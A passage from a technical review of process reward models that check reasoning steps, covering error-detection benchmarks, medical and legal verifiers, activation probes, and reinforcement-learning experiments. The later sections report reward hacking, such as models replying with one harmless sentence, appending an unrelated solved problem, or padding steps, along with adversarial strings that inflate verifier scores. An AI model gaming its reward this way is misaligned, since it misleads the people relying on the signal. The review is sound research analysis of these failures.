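Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing the Qwen PRM's result as significantly worse than random guessing. They assume that guessing would give 50% accuracy on both correct and flawed solutions, but with about nine steps to choose from, it would find the first wrong step in far fewer than half of the flawed ones.

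Weaker models failed mainly by approving almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5, and its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions averaged 49.4%. Together, the 2.5 and the 49.4% imply that it passed about 98% of sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of flawed ones. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The human experts rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, another open model, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

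Longer reasoning helped some models. It raised the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5 to 74.6 at judging individual steps. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller model in the same family made almost no difference, although voting had helped to label ScalePRM's training data.

Pandit and colleagues also found that when the three frontier models checked their own steps, the share they judged correctly was usually larger than the share they had written correctly. They take this as reason for optimism that a checker can be less capable than the model it checks. But exceeding the share written correctly takes little skill, because a checker that approved every step would already match it.

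### Which kinds of error PRMs miss

ProcessBench records where the first error is but not what kind of error it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels, which cover the steps after the first error as well. Its nine categories fall into three groups:

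- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes a control category, in which the PRM must accept several correct solutions to the same problem.

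People scored 83.8 overall, and the best models in January 2025 scored 68.8. These scores combine an F1 score for correct steps with one for wrong steps, using weights that Song and colleagues chose to widen the gaps between models' scores. They therefore can't be compared with scores on ProcessBench.

The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 73.9 on soundness but only 60.3 on missing conditions and 50.4 on redundant steps. Random guessing would score about 50. The missing-conditions score is more worrying for hallucination detection, since human readers also find omissions hard to notice. A redundant step isn't false, so a PRM that has learned to judge correctness is unlikely to reject it.

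Song and colleagues also found that several PRMs were biased toward marking steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, identified 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

PRMBench scores barely correlated with how well PRMs chose among eight finished solutions. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* ranked last of seven on PRMBench but second at choosing solutions. Their scores at choosing solutions were so close that the order may be mostly chance, but the result fits the Qwen team's earlier finding that best-of-N is a poor test of error detection.

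The main weakness of PRMBench is that its errors were inserted artificially, and Pandit and colleagues point out that such errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved just over 92% of the changes, which suggests that some labels are wrong. GPRM has since scored 74.6, but it trained on inserted errors and on data from PRM800K, so some of its advantage may come from the similarity between its training data and the benchmark.

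### Changing the wording or the question

A detector should ignore changes in wording and react to changes in logic. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested whether two PRMs do this in *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026). Both PRMs have 7 billion parameters; one is from the Qwen team and the other from Skywork. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions or their questions, and measured how much each PRM's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1.

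| Edit | Should the score fall? | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
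| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs passed the first half of the test, since rewording hardly affected their scores. They did worse on the second half, where the question was swapped for a different one. In one case, the solution works out how many miles Jeff walks to work, but the new question asks for the length of a red rope. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Qwen PRM's scores mostly stayed high after such swaps, while Skywork's typically fell by about 0.8. However, the averages in their summary table show a larger drop for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which PRM handles swapped questions worse, but either way, at least one of them often gives a good score to a solution that answers a different question.

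The inserted assumptions were sentences such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", which the problem gave no reason to assume. With these, the Qwen PRM's score often fell by the full amount but in many other cases hardly moved, while Skywork's scores fell only a little on average. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the rest of the solution might never use the assumption. Still, an unwarranted assumption counts as an error in ProcessBench, and a detector of invented claims should flag it.

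Tiwari and colleagues conclude from the edit tests, and from experiments in which they trained models on PRM scores, that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. The edit tests alone don't support such a strong claim. Changing a walk in the question from 3 miles to 8 left the solution as fluent as before, yet edits of this kind cut the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 on average. The PRM evidently compares some details of the solution with the question, though it misses some mismatches.

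### When a solution corrects itself

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and fix it. Suppose a model writes *x* = 2, finds that this fails a check, changes it to *x* = 3 and finishes the problem. Under ProcessBench's rules, *x* = 2 is still the first wrong step, even though the model corrected it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) goes further and defines every continuation of a flawed beginning as flawed. That makes sense when a solution builds on its mistake, but not when it has repaired it.

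In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) proposed different rules, under which a step that builds on an error is wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right. To see how existing PRMs handle corrections, they tested the PRMs on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model that wrote the solutions later corrected.

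| PRM | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 79% | 27% |

The lower scores are failures only if the PRM's job is to judge the finished solution. If its job is to find the first false statement, it should flag a mistake even when the model later corrects it. A student reading the solution needs to know whether the final argument holds, while a developer who wants to find every mistake also needs to know about the ones the model fixed, and a single F1 score can't measure how well a PRM does both jobs.

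Self-correction adds noise to labels derived from continuations, so Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model label each step according to their rules. The PRM they trained on these labels reached a conventional F1 score of 0.83 on their own step-level test, compared with 0.77 for the next best PRM.

Access to later steps also helps GPRM judge exploratory steps, which can look like mistakes until the rest of the solution uses them. Zhang and colleagues found that the model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it wasn't given the later steps, and in 15.7% when it was. They attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer mistaking exploratory steps for errors.

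### Rare errors and false alarms

About 65% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain errors. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, and a detector with a good F1 score on the benchmark can then produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a tutoring service checks 1,000 solutions, of which 5% are flawed, with a detector that catches 60% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones:

| | Solutions | Flagged |
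|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 50 | 30 |
| Sound | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags (24%) are right, even though the detector's F1 score of 72 is higher than ScalePRM's. With ProcessBench's mix of solutions, about 92% of its flags would be right. o1-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of sound solutions on average across the four sets of problems. If 5% of solutions were flawed, even o1-mini's flags would be right only about half the time at best.

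A rate of 5% is realistic for easy problems, since 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. False alarms matter less on olympiad problems, where errors are common. A developer can reduce false alarms by having the PRM flag only steps with lower scores, but it will then miss more real errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who checks the flags. A second model can recheck 95 sound solutions with little compute, but a teacher who finds that three out of four warnings are wrong may stop reading them.

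## Tests of detecting invented facts and unsupported claims

The errors in ProcessBench are mathematical. "Hallucination" usually means an invented fact, such as an invented blood test or a made-up court case, which a reward model can't catch by redoing a calculation.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers research up to June 2025. Several of the studies it describes found that the reasoning models of that time hallucinated more often on factual questions than models that answered directly. They were also worse at declining questions that have no answer.

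### One detector for each kind of error

In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) sorted the hallucinations in mathematical solutions into six types and trained a separate PRM to detect each one. They compared these detectors with a plain PRM and with two general models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which they prompted to find the errors.

| Type of error | Example | FG-PRM | Plain PRM | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
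|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The user gave away 2 apples, but the model says 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Logical inconsistency | A week has 7 days, so it has 6 × 24 = 144 hours | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Asked for 25 ÷ 100 as a fraction, the model answers 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | – | – | – | – |
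| Factual inconsistency | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Fabrication | The population of Atlantis is about 1.2 million | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

These are standard F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged steps that contain the error) with recall (the share of such errors that the detector flags). They follow from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues published for solutions with inserted errors. The table leaves out calculation errors because the published figures for them contradict each other. FG-PRM's published F1 score is 0.40, but its precision and recall would give 0.47.

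Li and colleagues made the training data from correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. A language model, Llama-3-70B, first checked whether a step could contain a given type of error, since a step that only multiplies two numbers, for example, has no fact to falsify. It then wrote a wrong version of the step, following instructions and two examples. For fabrications, the instructions suggested inventing something like a "Grand Treaty of Lisbon" that fits the context and contradicts nothing well known. This produced 12,000 training examples from each dataset, spread evenly over the six types of error.

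FG-PRM beat the plain PRM on every error type, but its training set was much larger and contained inserted errors like those in the test, while the plain PRM's came from about 700 human-labeled solutions. The result therefore doesn't show that sorting errors into types helps. A test in which the models chose among 64 solutions to each problem gives better evidence. A single PRM trained on the inserted errors with plain right-or-wrong labels chose a correct answer for 54% of MATH problems, and FG-PRM's six detectors together did so for 57%.

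One of the paper's examples shows errors the detectors can miss. A box has edges of 5, 7 and 11, so its surface area is 334. The solution gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70 and gets a total of 338. It then rewrites the sum incorrectly but states the right answer. FG-PRM scored the rewritten sum 0.07 for logical consistency, while the PRM without error types passed it at 0.80. But FG-PRM gave 0.87 to the step with the false multiplication, a plain calculation error.

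### Why facts are harder to check than contradictions

Li and colleagues report that the prompted models did better than FG-PRM at detecting factual inconsistency and fabrication, which they attribute to the prompted models' larger size and greater knowledge. A detector can catch the mistake about the apples just by comparing the step with the question, but it must already know that the capital of Australia is Canberra. A small PRM can use only the facts it retained from its original training, and labels on mathematical solutions add few new ones.

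This explanation fits fabrication better than factual inconsistency. On factual inconsistency, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.01 higher than FG-PRM, Claude scored lower than FG-PRM, and all four detectors found fewer than half of the errors. On fabrication, the prompted models were nearly perfect. An invented treaty in an algebra solution may be easier to notice than a fabrication that a model would produce on its own, but FG-PRM was trained on inventions of this kind and still missed more than a third of them.

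Li and colleagues also tested the detectors on natural errors in GPT-3.5's solutions to MATH problems. Five experts in language processing marked the errors, with 50 solutions for each error type. FG-PRM scored 0.53 on context inconsistencies, against 0.39 for the plain PRM, while the general models again scored slightly higher on false facts and fabrications. The researchers selected only solutions that contained errors, so the test doesn't measure how often the detectors would flag errors in a correct solution.

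A model can also misstate a fact it knows. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) separates these errors, which result from the preceding reasoning, from errors that result from missing knowledge. As models improve, errors from missing knowledge become rare, but many errors about known facts remain. A detector may not need to know more than the model that wrote the reasoning to catch these, because asking about the fact separately, without the preceding reasoning, may be enough.

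### Medicine and law

Another way to supply the missing knowledge is to train a PRM on the subject. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,500 medical questions. They had language models insert 14 types of error into correct reasoning, including invented findings, replaced medical facts and deleted safety checks. 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one case, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result for a tumour marker at step five and relies on it in steps eight and nine, but still reaches the right diagnosis.

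The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps.

| Detector | Main score | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on data made in the same way | 86.6 | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted models | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| The best mathematics PRM | 62.7 | 31.7% |
| Med-PRM, an earlier medical PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% |

The mathematics PRM missed about two-thirds of the wrong steps. Med-PRM caught most of them but also flagged many correct steps, which made it the worst of the four overall.

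Transfer from medicine to mathematics worked better. The new medical PRM scored 55.3 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K, although it had not been trained on any labelled mathematical steps. This seems to have depended on its base model, which is from the Qwen family. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same medical data, it did slightly better in medicine but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench. The medical data may have trained both models to look for mistakes, while their ability to recognise mathematical ones came from their base models.

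The trained medical PRM was much better at detecting some types of error than others. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, but only 67.2% of replaced medical facts, 68.8% of deleted safety checks and 53.4% of the errors made by deleting a necessary earlier step. Zheng and colleagues found that training on more examples of these deletions helped, but also caused more false alarms.

The benchmark provides some evidence that having people check the labels helps. When the PRM was trained on data the physicians hadn't reviewed, the share of wrong steps it caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of sound solutions with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The physicians sometimes disagreed, however. In a sample of 1,000 cases, two of them gave the same verdict on 84.7% of the steps.

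The PRM's lead over GPT-5.4 would probably be smaller in a hospital, because the PRM was trained on errors produced by the same method as those in the test. It caught 81% of the errors inserted into expert-written reasoning but only 69% of those inserted into model-written reasoning, which is what a detector would have to check in practice. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the altered solutions, which had mistakes in about a third of their steps.

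Evidence from law is thinner. *LegalReasoner* (2025) describes a verifier for the steps of a court judgment. Each training label is the lowest of three ratings, which cover whether the step agrees with the facts of the case and with legal logic, whether it advances the judgment, and whether it could lead to the correct judgment. A step that misstates the evidence therefore gets a low label even if it advances the argument. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on whole legal answers instead of steps. Strong general models were the most reliable judges, and reward models fine-tuned for judging transferred less well to law.

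### Checking steps against documents

A detector can also check sentences against a reference text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which uses its detector's verdicts in training, tells a language model to treat a given text as the only source of truth. The model answers "yes" if a sentence agrees fully with the text, and "no" if the sentence contradicts it, adds something invented, or makes an omission that changes the meaning. It answers "neutral" for phrases that make no claim, such as "So, final summary:".

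This kind of checker needs much less knowledge, but it only establishes whether the source supports a step. If the source is out of date, the checker will reject a true step. In ordinary use, somebody also has to find the right source.

In *FaithMed* (2026), the medical model searches for evidence as it reasons, and a judge scores each step on the criteria that apply at that point. The judge checks whether the model asks a good question in the first step, searches for useful evidence, and then appraises and applies what it finds. The judge sees the retrieved evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. But if the search misses an important study, a step can be faithful to the retrieved evidence and still be wrong.

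Medical guidelines seem useful for checking a model's reasoning because they set out which decision should follow from which finding. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) points out that different guidelines can reach the same outcome by different routes, so a checker based on only one route will penalise sound steps from the others. Its method compares the model's reasoning with several candidate routes and weights each route by how well it scores. It gives no credit for the steps if the final answer is wrong.

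A step may also contain several claims, only one of which is false. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two methods, HalluMeasure and CLATTER, that split a response into claims. CLATTER then finds the evidence for each claim, checks whether the claim follows from it, and combines the verdicts. Splitting avoids giving one score to a sentence that is only partly true, and unlike PRM scoring, it doesn't depend on where the line breaks fall.

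### Scoring every word

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenHD, a detector that scores each token instead of each step. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit. The researchers trained versions of TokenHD with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only mathematical solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. Four other models marked the wrong passages in these solutions, and the researchers combined their marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

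In May 2026 they compared TokenHD with PRMs from the Qwen team. The scores below are F1 scores for tokens in flawed solutions:

| Test questions | Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | TokenHD, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 34.6 | 64.6 |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 21.6 | 68.5 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 13.8 | 65.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.1 | 65.5 |
| FinQA (finance) | 13.7 | 64.4 |

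The comparison is unfair to the PRMs. A PRM gives one score per step, so Min and colleagues assigned that score to every token in the step. Suppose a step has 40 tokens and eight of them contain the error. A PRM that flags exactly this step has found the error, but 32 of the 40 flagged tokens count as false alarms. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%, so its F1 score is 33. A perfect PRM could therefore score about as low as the Qwen PRM did on MATH-500.

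This can't easily explain why the Qwen PRM did so much worse on science and finance than on MATH-500, unless the science and finance steps were much longer or their errors much shorter. More likely, a PRM trained on mathematics transfers poorly to other subjects, as in medicine. A fairer comparison would also turn TokenHD's token scores into step scores, by taking the highest in each step, and test it on a benchmark built for PRMs.

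Min and colleagues also tested how much the finer scores help a model correct its mistakes. They gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems and up to three chances to correct each one. It corrected 16.9% when they told it only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when they marked suspect paragraphs and 19.9% when they marked suspect tokens. Marking the true errors raised this only to 20.3%. The paragraph marks came from TokenHD's own scores, so the difference between 19.1% and 19.9% depends only on the size of the marked passage. Marking paragraphs was almost as useful for correcting solutions as marking the exact words.

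Unlike FG-PRM and the medical PRM, TokenHD learned from errors that a model had made by itself. This is an advantage because researchers can't be sure that models make errors like the ones they insert. However, researchers know where inserted errors are, while natural errors have to be found. GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in the test solutions, and the test excluded solutions with a wrong answer in which they found no error, so it is missing the errors that are hardest to find.

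The results also depend on which model wrote the solutions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, TokenHD's score on MATH-500 fell from 64.6 to 41.4. On two sets of programming problems, it scored 49.4 and 41.3. Adding code to its training data raised those scores to 73.6 and 70.2.

Min and colleagues designed TokenHD mainly to detect logical errors and wrong intermediate results rather than invented facts, because they expect search tools to prevent most factual errors. Its good scores on science and finance questions may come largely from detecting bad reasoning about correct facts.

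### Reading a model's internal activations

The detectors so far judge the text, while another approach looks for signs of an error in the model writing it. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text). The questions came from MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine several facts, and from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each sentence counted as a step. Claude 4.5 labelled more than 200,000 steps, and people checked a sample.

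One probe estimates whether the current step introduces something false or unsupported, and a second estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong by that point. A model can recover from an error, so the second probe's score can fall, though in practice it rose quickly and fell only after several corrective steps.

Lu and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong item a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

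| Model that wrote the reasoning | Steps labelled wrong | AUROC for single steps | AUROC for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 13.7% | 93.3% | 92.2% |

The probes did best on DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three trained to reason at length. For Llama, they classified whole solutions correctly 78% of the time, but about 73% of its solutions ended in a hallucinated answer, so a detector that always predicted an error would have been nearly as accurate.

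Early errors were the hardest to detect. The probes caught only about a third of the wrong steps in the first third of Llama's reasoning, compared with more than 80% in the last third. This limits the benefit of checking steps while the model is still writing, one of the method's main attractions. Catching early errors would save the most work, because later steps build on them.

Lu and colleagues compared their probes only with other methods that read activations, so their results don't show whether a probe beats a PRM. The labels also measure agreement with Claude, which could itself miss a false fact. Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. The same limit applies to the Reasoning Score that Pan and colleagues describe, which estimates how deeply a model is reasoning by comparing its layers' predictions.

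### Comparing several attempts

One way to detect invented facts without documents or activations is to ask a model the same question several times. If the model has learned the answer, its responses should agree, while invented details are likely to vary. Most versions compare only the final answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* that this misses cases where the answers agree but the reasoning differs. In their example, three of a model's four answers mention New York City, but the reasoning behind them differs and contains unsupported claims.

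Their method, RACE, takes a main response and five more samples. A small model shortens each chain of thought to the steps that matter for the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the steps of the main response contradict the other samples
- how much the final answers differ
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- how many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning disappear from the shortened version, as a sign of speculation.

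Wang and colleagues tested RACE on six reasoning models with four sets of factual questions. A language model judged whether each answer was a hallucination by comparing it with a reference answer. RACE's AUROC ranged from 77% to 81% on HotpotQA, 81% to 91% on TriviaQA, 72% to 79% on NQ-Open and 74% to 89% on SQuAD. RACE usually beat methods that compare only answers, often by a few points. On HotpotQA, it scored 81.0% for QwQ-32B, compared with 78.2% for the best of those methods. Two of those methods beat RACE when the same model answered SQuAD questions.

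Shortening the reasoning was important. Comparing the full chains of thought instead, and adding the result to the best answer-based score, usually made performance worse, because the chains contain many ideas that the model tries and drops. Generating and scoring the samples took about 49% longer than producing a single response, or 41% longer when only the answers were compared.

These natural errors on factual questions are closer to the ordinary meaning of hallucination than anything in ProcessBench. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a PRM on them, and RACE scores only the final answer, so it can't identify which step is unreliable. RACE also depends on errors varying between attempts. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, for the same reasons, would look consistent.

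## Experiments that train models on step scores

Training a model on a PRM's scores is a harder test of the PRM than using it to rank solutions, because the model tends to learn to make errors that the PRM misses. Results so far range from a clear gain in accuracy to a model that stopped attempting problems.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Rahman and colleagues used ScalePRM's reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They first taught it a fixed layout on 113,000 solved problems, with separate tags for each step and for the answer. They then trained it on 17,000 other problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the experiments below also use. GRPO has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, here 16, and compares each solution's reward *R*_i with the rewards of the whole group:

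$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive *A*_i more likely and those with a negative *A*_i less likely. If four of the 16 solutions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, *A*_i is about +1.7 for each of the four and about −0.6 for each of the others. If all 16 earn the same reward, every *A*_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

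A solution scored 1 if the generative PRM's final verdict on it was "yes" and the solution followed a few format rules. Otherwise, it scored 0. The PRM had no access to the answer key.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy on six sets of problems |
|---|---|
| None (layout training only) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| Verdict of a PRM that marks each step | 44.1% |
| Verdict of a PRM that explains and marks each step | 47.4% |

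These figures come from one answer per problem, and two of the six sets are competitions with only 30 problems each, so a few lucky answers could shift the scores. But the lead held when the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, with averages of 45.2% for the best PRM and 41.4% for known answers.

The result is only indirect evidence for step rewards. The PRM examined every step, but the model received only the final verdict, which applied equally to good and bad steps. The PRM had also learned from checks by a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, which an answer key can't supply. Rahman and colleagues measured only final answers, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model's trace error went up or down.

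Tiwari and colleagues got the opposite result in March 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the score a small Skywork PRM gave the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 rounds of training, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM trained to find mistakes gives it the highest score. The paper's abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

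To find out what the Skywork run had taught the model, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641, but the rephrased ones scored 0.472. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on wording. The other 57% survived the rephrasing, but the model's accuracy was too low for most of that to have come from better reasoning. The comparison would have been cleaner if they had also rephrased the untrained model's solutions. The correction would probably be small, though, because rephrasing lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in their edit tests.

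### What could explain the difference

| | ScalePRM | Skywork run | Qwen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 7 billion parameters, specialised in mathematics | 1.5 billion, general | 1.5 billion, general |
| Training problems | 17,000 of mixed difficulty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 |
| PRM | 14 billion parameters, writes explanations | 1.5 billion, gives numbers | 7 billion, gives numbers |
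| Reward | Final verdict, if the format is valid | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Outcome | 47.4% accuracy | Reward above 0.8, accuracy of 3–4% at best | Reward of 1.0, accuracy of 0% |

No experiment has varied these one at a time, but the details of the two papers narrow things down.

The model's starting ability probably matters a good deal. ScalePRM's model already solved 79% of the problems in MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, so a typical group contained both right and wrong solutions, and the PRM could score the right ones higher. Tiwari's model could solve almost nothing on the AIME. If the reward had come from an answer key, all 16 solutions in nearly every group would have scored zero, and the model would have learned nothing from them. A PRM still gives those 16 wrong solutions different scores, and the model learns from the differences even if they only reflect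 style. Tiwari and colleagues showed that PRM scores can diverge from accuracy, but they didn't train a comparison model on known answers, so it's unclear whether another reward would have worked better on these problems.

The PRMs also differ in how easily their scores can be inflated. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, using eight problems for the search and eight others as a test. On the test problems, the best string, which consisted largely of connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same kind of search raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM only from 0.32 to 0.38, and failed completely against the Qwen PRM. Yet reinforcement learning exploited the Qwen PRM faster. The search tests only whether added strings raise scores, whereas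 reinforcement learning can also exploit a PRM that gives high scores to nearly empty responses.

The design of the reward seems to matter most, because ScalePRM also failed when Rahman and colleagues left out the format rules. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds of training and accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though both the model and the PRM were much larger than in the Skywork run. The model attempted the problem, then appended an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the PRM scored the appended solution as correct. The rules that stopped this require exactly one answer, in one box, with no text after it. They would also have given the one-sentence reply in the Qwen run a reward of zero. They might not have helped in the Skywork run, where the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning.

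Rewards that don't score steps are also vulnerable to appending. A generative ORM, which gave a verdict without marking the steps, collapsed in the same way after about 400 rounds. So did a reward that used no reward model and treated the most common of the 16 answers as correct. It worked about as well as checking against known answers for 150 rounds, until the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

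Rahman and colleagues could diagnose these failures because their test problems had known answers. People most want to use a PRM on tasks without an answer key, where the reward curve alone would have looked like excellent progress.

### Why adding up step scores invites padding

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. If each step of a solution earns a positive score, the easiest way to raise the sum is to write more steps. Take the five-step solution discussed earlier, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60, and add five trivially true steps that score 0.98 each:

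| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | Padded solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.70 | 8.60 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The padding more than doubles the sum of the step scores but leaves the faulty fourth step unchanged. Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the extra steps reduce the faulty step's effect on the average.

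*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes a training method called PURE that uses the minimum instead:

$$\text{maximise the average of } \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

Here *r*_1 to *r*_n are the PRM's scores for the *n* steps of a solution, and the average is over the solutions the model writes. Only the worst step determines a solution's value, so padding doesn't raise it. To raise it, the model has to repair or remove the worst step.

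When Tiwari's Qwen run used the lowest step score as its reward, the model removed every step that could be wrong. Using the minimum can therefore reward solutions with too few steps, whereas summing the scores rewards solutions with too many. This is why PURE also needs a reward that an empty solution can't earn. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it mixes in a small share of rewards for correct answers.

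Rahman and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in the same set of experiments. One of their rewards gave 60% of its weight to the PRM's verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct:

$$R = 0.4 \times \frac{\text{steps marked correct}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \times \text{verdict}$$

The model responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training but took 39 steps after 270 rounds, with single additions spread over several lines. This reward gave the worst accuracy of the four tested. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps in the solution, so a correct step in a ten-step solution was worth a tenth of a point. With this reward, the model put its whole solution into a single step, which was worth a full point.

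The best of the four kept the verdict as the reward but used the step marks to decide where to apply it. The update reinforced only the steps marked correct in solutions that did well, and discouraged only the steps marked wrong in solutions that did badly. On three sets of problems, this reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone, which is direct evidence that step marks can help in training. But this version needed a penalty on the number of steps. Without one, solutions kept getting longer, and the PRM, which struggled to judge long solutions, marked few of their steps as wrong.

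Liu and colleagues describe two related remedies that another group tried, called Clip and Delta. Clip limits how much reward can build up from high step scores. Delta rewards the change in score from one step to the next, much like the advantages described earlier, so a step that leaves the score unchanged earns no reward. They also describe methods that use the answer to decide whether a solution is good and the PRM to make finer distinctions. VPPO finds the first mistake in a failed solution and penalises only the steps from that mistake onward, while PAPO compares step quality only among solutions that reached the right answer.

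These methods only partly follow the original idea, because they still require an answer key. According to the survey, PRMs overall often beat ORMs at choosing among solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### DeepSeek's change of course

DeepSeek came to a similar conclusion when it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its report lists PRMs among the approaches that didn't work. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and having people do it would not scale. The researchers also wrote that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it uses more computing and complicates the training process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding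 a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

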